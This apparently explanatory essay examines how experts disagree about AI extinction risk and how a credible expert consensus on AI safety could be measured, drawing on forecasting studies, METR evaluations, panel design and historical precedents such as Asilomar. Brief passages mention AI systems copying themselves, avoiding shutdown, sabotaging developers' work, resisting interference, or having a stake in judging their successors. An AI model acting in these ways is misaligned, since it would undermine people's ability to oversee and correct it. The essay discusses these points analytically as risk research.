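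When the interviewers asked what evidence would change people's minds, several people mentioned the *time horizon*, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One company researcher was waiting for a horizon of 40 hours and thought it might take five more doublings of about four months each, which would mean spring 2027. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 40 hours in January 2027.

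This milestone is arriving slightly ahead of schedule, and AI has already reached others, including top results in the International Mathematical Olympiad. That doesn't necessarily mean the doubters have changed their minds, because a sceptic can always conclude that a test was the wrong one once a machine passes it.

### Eight weeks of argument

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other. Some critics blamed a lack of serious engagement, and in 2023 the institute set out to test whether people disagree because they have not listened to each other.

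The follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, used *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group. From April to May 2023, the participants read background material, debated online and held about 35 moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

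At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

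The two sides seem to have understood each other's arguments and still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. People can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, but 80 hours is far more than most experts will ever spend on their opponents' reasons.

The participants also proposed about 250 *cruxes*, events that might change their estimates if they happened, or didn't happen, by 2030. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk if a crux happened and if it didn't. Participants gave the first figure directly, and the researchers calculated the second from their other answers.

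| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens / if not | Concerned, if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their minds about the risk | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32% |
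| Somebody finds a solution to alignment | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 24% |

Improvements in AI's mathematical ability would hardly move the sceptics, who had already expected AI to become capable. They wanted to see dangerous behaviour. A finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1 per cent, and they put the chance of such a finding at just 1 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether AI could do this would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is closer than any theorem to what the sceptics asked for, though it does not meet their condition by itself.

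Each group would also be swayed much more by its own experts than by the other side's. The sceptics would follow other superforecasters, and the concerned participants would follow alignment researchers. This is reasonable, but it means a consensus could form within each group without spreading to the other.

The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought that AI would very probably exceed human performance at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance. They disagreed far more about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

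This disagreement came from different assumptions about which evidence to trust. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and saw no reason why humans should fare better against something cleverer than themselves. No obvious experiment would show which starting point was better.

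The disagreement could matter a great deal to a regulator. Spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, the sceptics' final estimate comes to about 1 in 64,000 a year and the concerned group's to about 1 in 350. Tegmark cites a limit for reactor meltdowns of one in 10,000 years, which the sceptics' figure would meet and the concerned group's would exceed almost thirtyfold. However, the limit for the loss of humanity should presumably be far stricter than for a meltdown, and several sceptics considered their own figures worryingly high. One thought policymakers should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die as to a 25 per cent chance.

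The study involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how much a typical pair of experts would change their minds. But participants in adversarial collaborations in other fields also seldom switch sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when participants were asked whether anybody's beliefs had shifted, about 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Participants more often came away with a better idea of when each theory holds.

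### What events have shown

Events since 2023 have tested some of these expectations. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI did so in 2025. On 38 of the tournament's near-term questions, which covered several kinds of global risk, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI.

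In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

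This should make anyone less confident that AI will change slowly. It is also a reason to take company researchers' predictions about capabilities more seriously, whatever their motives. But it doesn't test anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction. Someone who was right to expect rapid progress could still be wrong to expect catastrophe.

The best evidence about AI's effect on AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

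Experts can still disagree about how much progress has sped up. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the data might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

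Other experts cannot easily check which reading is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

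People with the same data can still reach different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, and Anthropic disagreed.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI starts to improve itself beyond human control in 2027. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

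### Agreement about speed without agreement about control

Mowshowitz also expects that self-improvement on this schedule would probably kill everyone. METR's findings about speed support only the forecast of fast progress. Predicting extinction also requires assuming that methods for aligning AI will fail as systems become more capable, and the findings don't show whether those methods will fail.

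People who agree about how fast AI will advance can still disagree about almost everything else. Field's interviewees disagreed about what would happen once AI could do research without human help. They split on whether AI could improve itself far past human ability and, independently, on whether that would be good. Some optimists thought people could still set the goals and enjoy the benefits, while pessimists thought companies would remove people from the process once doing so gave better results.

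Some leading alignment researchers are still not convinced that alignment will work. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. He said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Both judgements depend on the current state of the science, so neither man has ruled out changing his mind if methods improve.

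The cruxes from 2023 suggest that solving alignment by 2030 would narrow the disagreement far more than any other crux in the table. The concerned group's median risk estimate would fall to 2 per cent, leaving less than two percentage points between the two sides. But both groups put the chance of a solution by then at only 5 per cent, and they would still have to agree that a proposed solution worked.

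Evidence about capabilities can bring experts closer to agreement by making sceptics more worried, but that kind of agreement is no reason to lift a restriction. Faster progress may even delay agreement on safety, because alignment researchers have to show that their methods work on systems that keep changing.

### No shared picture of what would happen

Experts may also disagree because they are imagining different things. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that the field lacks clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. Conitzer, an academic AI researcher and game theorist, came to this view partly through an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The organisers asked his working group to list specific, achievable conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement.

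One member could not imagine a reasonable list and dropped out. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with the good of humanity. Somebody wanted assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, apparently in earnest. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind, which he sorts into three levels:

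1. AI becomes much better at what it does now, such as hacking and proving theorems, but stays mostly in the digital world.
2. AI acts directly in the physical world, for example by running factories of robots, and people can still follow its reasoning.
3. AI thinks in ways that people cannot understand, so they could not give it useful guidance even if it asked. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

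Better computer security might be enough for someone who expects the first outcome, and almost irrelevant to someone who expects the third. Two experts could therefore agree about how well each safety measure works and still reject each other's lists of measures. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would argue that the second outcome is likely and the third is not.

His working group was small and sceptical from the start, so its difficulties don't prove that no group could do better. Researchers have also built mathematical models of AI improving itself, but these mainly concern the speed of the process, and Conitzer is asking what the world would look like afterwards. Instrumental convergence is perhaps the nearest thing to a general theory of that, since it should apply at every level, but it predicts only that AI would seek resources and resist interference, not whether people would understand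 what was happening.

One popular proposal is to have AI do the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes help from AI but considers full automation close to a contradiction, because building the system that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did. They would have to get it right without knowing which outcome they were preparing for.

Disagreement about the risk also leads to disagreement about what kind of problem the developers face. Conitzer imagines two developers who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it and causes expected damage *r* to both. If the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2*r* when both start. But perhaps self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, in which case two attempts are no more dangerous than one and each developer gets 1 − *r*. Conitzer works through several values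 of *r*, and the general pattern follows from the same payoffs:

| Expected damage | If the risks add up | If two attempts are no riskier than one |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below ½ | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| *r* between ½ and 1 | Both start, although both would be better off if neither did | Both start, and both gain |
| *r* above 1 | Neither starts | Neither starts, or both start because each expects the other to |

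The middle case on the left is the prisoner's dilemma, often used to explain the AI race. Each developer gains by starting, whatever the other does, so a promise to hold back is worth little unless somebody enforces it. Conitzer compares the bottom case on the right to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles, the other might as well too, but both would happily refrain if each could trust the other to do the same.

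Experts who think *r* is small will see no need for an agreement. Others will want a credible promise or a law with penalties, depending on how large they think *r* is and whether they think the risks add up. Conitzer does not propose a value for *r*. He thinks nobody yet understands the risks well enough to say that recursive self-improvement is safe.

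## When is agreement among experts good evidence, and how should it be measured?

Agreement among experts is good evidence for a claim if they would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. If most AI researchers came to say that developers could build advanced AI safely, they might have found out that it was true. But they might instead be relying on the same faulty test, working for companies that need that conclusion, or using "safely" to mean different things. A regulator who cannot check the claim directly has to work out which explanation is most likely.

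### What else could explain an agreement

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that outsiders may infer that a claim is true from expert consensus when shared knowledge best explains that consensus. Experts may instead be right by luck, be misled in the same direction, or decide to present a single view whatever they think individually. Leading geneticists presented a single view in a 1956 report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. They left out their wide disagreement about how much radiation was safe because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. AI researchers could feel similar pressure if governments were waiting for a clear answer.

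A false consensus can also last without anybody hiding anything. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers, although the actual cause was a bacterium. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking. These influences were largely unrelated, but they all reinforced the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics to get his colleagues to reconsider.

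Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus that meets three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree:

- *Shared standards*: the experts use the key terms in the same way and agree on what counts as evidence.
- *Varied evidence*: several kinds of evidence appear to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- *Social diversity*: the people who agree differ in background, employer and interests.

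People can agree on a text without agreeing on what it means, which makes the need for shared standards easy to overlook. At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, countries reached a consensus on population policy partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. Experts could likewise agree that advanced AI can be developed "safely and controllably" but mean different things by it. They don't have to agree about everything, however. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same equations, and Miller would limit their consensus to what the equations predict. AI researchers could similarly disagree about whether a model has goals but agree on how to measure how often it sabotages its developers' work.

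Varied evidence helps because a flaw in one method is unlikely to distort the others in the same way. Scientists, for example, trust a pattern more when they see it under several kinds of microscope. For an AI system, the evidence might include tests, an analysis of its internal workings and its record in use, all supporting the same conclusion and preferably collected by different teams. When a company withholds evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's findings, outside experts cannot tell whether it supports the same conclusion as the rest.

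Miller uses a thought experiment to explain why diversity among experts matters even when the evidence is varied. Several kinds of study all find that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of them. The data are the same, but the industry's money is now a better explanation of the agreement. A consensus on AI would be most convincing if it included people with no stake in AI companies, researchers from rival countries, and some who had previously expected a disaster.

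### How much dissent to allow

Solomon (2001) argues in *Consensus in Science* that science has often progressed without a consensus, so consensus has no special claim to truth. If so, some researchers might know how to develop advanced AI safely while much of the field still disagreed, and a ban that depended on consensus would last too long. The ulcer case illustrates the opposite danger, that a consensus could form too soon. A regulator can reduce one of these risks only by accepting more of the other. Lifting a ban too soon could do far more damage than lifting it too late, and some of that damage might be irreversible.

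Even a cautious regulator should not ask for unanimity. Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that this standard harms scientific discussion and makes scientists less open about their disagreements. They think a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that deliberation is better when it includes a minority nobody can dismiss. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which a group lets a conclusion stand as its position and reports accurately how many members still disagree.

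Unanimity is also very unlikely in a large group. Miller imagines 100 people who each have a 95 per cent chance of believing something. If they make up their minds independently, all 100 will believe it less than 1 per cent of the time, but more than 90 will believe it about 97 per cent of the time.

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that later research is very unlikely to overturn a claim once at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists regard it as established fact. His argument applies to scientific communities that are large, international and diverse.

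Such a high threshold requires a large survey. If exactly 95 per cent of a field accepts a claim, a random sample of 100 researchers will reach the threshold only about 62 per cent of the time. Vickers and his colleagues have tested a quick way to survey many more. In June 2023, coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists at their own institutions and asked how strongly they agreed that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Answering took about ten seconds, and 6,807 scientists (34 per cent) replied. That is more than twice the response rate for the much longer survey of AI researchers by Grace's team.

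A quick survey works for a question that scientists can answer from what they already know. Judging whether a set of AI safeguards is enough might take weeks, so someone who answered in ten seconds would mostly be repeating another person's conclusion. A quick survey could still be useful after a smaller panel had studied the evidence, because it would show whether the wider field trusted the panel's verdict.

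### Why AI papers are a poor guide

The best-known measurement of a scientific consensus was based on published papers rather than a survey of experts. For an article in *Science* in 2004, the historian Naomi Oreskes analysed the abstracts of 928 papers on global climate change published in refereed journals between 1993 and 2003. About three-quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that human activity was warming the climate, and none rejected the claim. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

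Oreskes could do this because climate researchers often reveal their view in their ordinary work. Someone who estimates how warming will affect harvests, or how to reduce emissions, usually assumes human influence on the climate. Most AI researchers don't reveal their view on safety in this way. A paper on faster training could come from someone who considers superintelligence harmless or someone who dreads it. Restricting the search to papers on AI safety would introduce a different bias, because many of their authors chose the subject out of worry.

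AI also changes too quickly for this method. A decade of AI papers would mostly be about obsolete systems, and companies keep some of the best evidence about current ones private. Climate researchers were explaining climate change that had already begun, whereas a consensus that AI development will be safe would be about systems that nobody has built yet. Measuring that consensus therefore requires asking experts directly.

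### Why a hundred experts may count as five

Asking more experts helps less than one might expect if the same things influence them all. Suppose *n* experts estimate the risk of a project, and each tends to be wrong by about the same amount. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel out in the average, whose variance is 1/*n* of a single expert's. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of a single expert's. The group then carries the weight of

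*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about five.

| Number of experts | Weight at *r* = 0.05 | Weight at *r* = 0.2 | Weight at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The weight never exceeds 1/*r*, however many people take part. At a correlation of 0.2, 10,000 experts are hardly better than 100. Including different kinds of expert helps much more. If the 100 experts came from five groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between groups, each group would count as about four independent experts and all five together as about 21.

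Strictly speaking, the formula applies only to averages of numerical estimates, but shared errors weaken a vote for the same reason. Nobody knows *r* for AI safety, because measuring an error requires knowing the right answer, but organisers could estimate it from questions that events later settle. The forecasts from 2022 are discouraging because superforecasters and AI experts erred in the same direction about AI progress.

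The philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that an expert's agreement adds weight only if the expert formed the opinion at least partly independently. Miller replies that people who discuss a question can correct each other's mistakes, and that a large group can divide up work that no individual could do alone. Discussion can therefore make experts' opinions more correlated and still make the group more accurate. Organisers can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by collecting everyone's opinion before they talk and again afterwards.

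### How a panel can contradict itself

A majority of experts can accept each condition for safety while a majority denies that development is safe. Suppose three experts agree that a project is safe if and only if its containment would hold and its monitoring would reveal any sabotage. One expert believes both conditions are met, another believes only the first is met, and the third believes only the second is met. Two of the three then accept each condition, but two also conclude that the project is not safe.

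| Expert | P: containment would hold | Q: monitoring would reveal sabotage | The project is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the panel is not. The project would go ahead if the law required the panel to accept the conditions, but not if it required the panel to judge the project safe. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule, majority or otherwise, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on linked questions like these if it allows any consistent set of individual opinions, counts everyone equally and treats every question the same way.

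A higher threshold makes the contradiction less likely but does not rule it out. If 95 per cent of experts accept each of two conditions, at least 90 per cent must accept both. With ten conditions, the minimum share who must accept all of them falls to 50 per cent, and with twenty it falls to zero. A survey could therefore find 95 per cent agreement that each of twenty safeguards would work even if every expert expected one of them to fail.

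A survey has to ask experts whether the project is safe overall, as well as whether it meets each condition for safety. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke considers both approaches. Experts could estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe, or they could say whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, much like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. If experts as a group accepted every condition on a list but still called the project unsafe, individual experts might doubt different safeguards, or they might think the list left something out. More testing could help ease doubts about the safeguards, but an incomplete list would need more safeguards.

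### Conflicts of interest and missing experts

An expert's approval is informative only if the expert is more likely to approve a safe project than an unsafe one. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a project is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Approval from a company employee who would approve 95 per cent of safe projects and 80 per cent of unsafe ones raises the chance that the project is safe to only 54 per cent. Approval from a sceptic who would approve 40 per cent of safe projects and 4 per cent of unsafe ones raises it to 91 per cent.

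A refusal, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the employee. If the employee refuses, the chance that the project is safe drops to 20 per cent, but if the sceptic refuses, it drops only to about 38 per cent. Warnings from inside the companies therefore deserve particular attention. Tegmark would exclude employees from the decision, which is sensible, but a panel should still question them confidentially, since some will otherwise keep quiet to protect their careers.

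Owning shares in an AI company creates an obvious conflict of interest, and depending on one for grants, computing power or access to its models creates a lesser one. Experts can also have an interest in caution. Finke warns that some people might spend money to keep an agreement in force even after development had become safe, and an organisation that raises money by warning of catastrophe might struggle to announce that the danger had passed. A panel should ask its members to disclose both kinds of interest.

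A consensus can also form because people who disagree leave. If 700 of 1,000 researchers at AI companies think development is safe enough and 300 do not, 70 per cent approve. If nine in ten of the 300 then resign, the share rises to 96 per cent, which is above Vickers's threshold, although nobody has changed their mind. The share is also higher if people who disagree never join the field because of their views. Safety organisations may have the opposite problem if people leave once they stop worrying. Survey organisers can deal with much of this by surveying the same experts every year, including those who change jobs. They could then report how many had changed their minds.

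The result can also depend on who counts as an expert. If only people who have trained a frontier model count, nearly all the experts will be current or former company staff. Limiting the group to people who have written safety papers would select experts who are unusually worried. A broader definition would include many AI researchers who have never studied the safeguards. No definition is neutral, so the organisers should publish the results under several. A consensus that held under all of them would be hard to attribute to the choice of experts.

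### AI systems as judges

The available tests suggest that AI is not yet a good judge of safety research, although it could read far more evidence than any panel and owns no shares in AI companies. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals on AI safety. Ten safety researchers scored them, four to each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

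The finished test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each, a researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers' scores matched these preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. No other model did clearly better than guessing. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* describes a November 2026 rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten percentage points either way, so the test is poor at ranking the models, but none has come close to the experts.

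Some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with the quality of the research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change the probability a model gave by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions discouraged this.

Before the discussions, the human researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time about which of two proposals on the same question was better. Afterwards, they agreed about 49 per cent of the time overall, but 68 per cent of the time when the judgement was a strongly confident one. Discussion seems to have helped people recognise which of their opinions others would share, without making them agree more overall. The 77 per cent figure therefore describes the clearest cases, which is a reason to expect less agreement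 on a hard question about safety.

However, the researchers had only about six minutes to assess each proposal before the discussion. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. A panel with months to work might agree more, particularly if it judged results instead of plans.

AI does much better when a program can check the answer, as with the Lean proofs of 2026, but no program can check in advance whether a superintelligence will be safe. Asking many AI systems would not help much either, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors is close to 1, so a thousand copies count as roughly one. A model might also have a stake in the decision if the panel was assessing its successor. A panel could still use AI to look for contradictions in a safety case, or for ways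 a catastrophe could happen that the developer missed, because people could check what it found.

### How to run an expert panel

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines independent opinions with an exchange of arguments. Experts answer questions separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Since the experts don't know who wrote what, a famous scientist's view carries no extra weight. But experts may still move towards the average to fit in, or because they are tired of defending an unusual answer.

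To limit this pressure, organisers should not treat agreement as the goal. The political scientist James Fishkin runs Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue and then fill in confidential questionnaires. He writes in *Dissensus on Consensus* (Cato Unbound, 2009) that participants' opinions showed no consistent tendency to move closer together. A panel on AI that met in person could vote by secret ballot to limit the pressure to agree.

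A panel also needs members who really disagree. *Disagreement and the Ethics of Belief* describes research in which groups with genuine disagreement did better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. People evidently reason better about what they actually believe. A panel on AI should therefore include some experts who expect the safeguards to fail and some who think the danger is exaggerated. The dissenters should write their own section of the panel's report, and the report should say how many members hold each view. If the geneticists of 1956 had followed this rule, readers would have seen how far apart their estimates of a safe dose were.

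The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, grades its conclusions by the strength of the evidence as well as by the degree of agreement. A conclusion can have high agreement but limited evidence, and a regulator would need to know if this were true of a consensus on AI. The climate panel also ties certain words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90. This scale would be too coarse for catastrophes, so an AI panel would have to give numbers instead. The scale's lowest grade, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1 per cent, so a risk of 1 in 200 would get the same label as a risk of one in a billion.

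### Agreeing on the evidence beforehand

Experts who disagree about whether AI is safe may still agree on what would settle the matter. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) explore this kind of "meta-consensus" in politics, where people agree on which considerations are relevant but disagree about the conclusion.

The *'AI Emergency Eject Criteria' Survey*, a 2023 proposal on an online forum, would have applied a similar idea to stopping AI development. It asked AI researchers what properties a hypothetical system would have to show before they would support a complete halt. The aim was to find an answer that at least 70 per cent of them accepted. AI laboratories could then try to produce those properties in small, harmless systems, which might reveal the danger before anyone built a system that could kill people. Governments would also know which warning signs to act on.

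Forum readers pointed out that people who already knew the arguments about AI risk would be the most likely to respond to the survey. They suggested explaining the background to everyone else and asking respondents about their experience and previous opinions. The survey doesn't seem to have produced any results, since nobody answered a later question about them.

Agreeing in advance on what would count as a warning sign is still a good idea, because it makes the sign harder to dismiss later. But the absence of warning signs would not show that development was safe, so experts would also have to specify in advance which findings would justify going ahead. It would make sense to require less agreement for a halt than for lifting one, because people could reverse a mistaken halt, although the delay to AI's benefits might do great harm.

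### What a survey should ask

Finke hopes that his proposed survey of American and Chinese experts might uncover unexpected common ground, including across the border. To find out whether experts think a set of safeguards is enough, the organisers would have to describe the safeguards, the AI systems and the developers in detail, define a catastrophe, and then ask something like this:

1. If every permitted developer used these safeguards, what is the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in the next ten years? Please answer in the form "1 in 1,000".
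2. What would the chance be if the present restriction stayed in force?
3. For each safeguard, how likely is it to work as described against an AI system that is trying to defeat it?
4. If all the safeguards worked as described, what chance of catastrophe would remain, and how would the catastrophe most probably happen?
5. What is the highest chance of catastrophe that you would accept in return for the benefits of going ahead?
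6. Which of the evidence have you examined yourself, and whose judgement do you rely on for the rest?
7. What finding in the next two years would change your answers most?
8. Who has employed or funded you in the past five years, do you own shares in an AI company, and have you ever left or turned down a job because of your views on AI risk?

The question about the present restriction matters because Finke suggests comparing the risk with and without an agreement. A ban has its own dangers, for instance if a country outside it takes the lead. Asking separately how much risk people would accept keeps their values apart from their forecasts, so a government with a different tolerance for risk could still use the forecasts. If most respondents relied on the same few people for evidence they had not examined, the organisers would know the answers were far from independent.

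The organisers can also check some answers against each other. Anyone who gives a higher chance of catastrophe when all the safeguards work than when some might fail has probably misunderstood a question or has no settled estimate. The organisers should give different wordings to random halves of the sample, because wording made a large difference in Grace's survey. In a survey of two countries, translators from both should agree on the wording before anyone answers, so that American and Chinese researchers who give the same answer are answering the same question.

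## How have other sciences decided that risky research could go ahead?

Experts in other sciences have rarely agreed that a fixed set of safeguards would make risky research safe. Molecular biologists agreed in 1975 to resume their work under precautions that they expected to revise. Physicists agreed that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions here many times. Scientists who edit human embryos or alter dangerous viruses have found it easier to agree on a pause than on the conditions for ending it. Biologists have so far agreed only that nobody should make mirror-image bacteria. Most of these decisions began with researchers, whereas governments negotiated the ozone agreements and arms treaties.

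| Case | Who agreed | What they agreed on | Main evidence | Verdict on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | About 150 invited scientists | Most experiments could resume under containment matched to the risk | Expert judgement, with few data | Enough for most experiments, subject to revision |
| Particle colliders, 1999–2008 | Small panels of physicists | The collisions posed no danger | Cosmic rays had long caused more energetic collisions | None needed |
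| Human germline editing, 2015 | The organisers of a summit | No clinical use until two conditions were met | Early experiments with unintended effects | Not yet adequate |
| Risky virus research, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | A temporary pause | Disputed estimates of risks and benefits | No agreement |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Dozens of scientists from several fields | Nobody should make mirror bacteria | Theory, and experiments on mirror molecules | Not adequate |

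### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He then planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to object, and Berg postponed that step. Two years later, researchers learned of an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from very different organisms, and they asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards.

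In July 1974 the academy's committee, chaired by Berg, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could carry it into other cells. The request had no legal force, but everyone complied, according to *The Asilomar Conference*, a history by Katja Grace (2015), who later surveyed AI researchers.

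In February 1975, about 150 people from 13 countries, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the participants agreed overwhelmingly on the final morning that work should resume with appropriate safeguards. They then argued about details until the lunch bell, when Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. About four people voted against it, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen, who protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

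If everyone voted, about 97 per cent were in favour, which would pass the 95 per cent threshold that Vickers proposes for established facts. But the vote was hurried and the wording was still changing, so the result is poor evidence of what 150 people believed.

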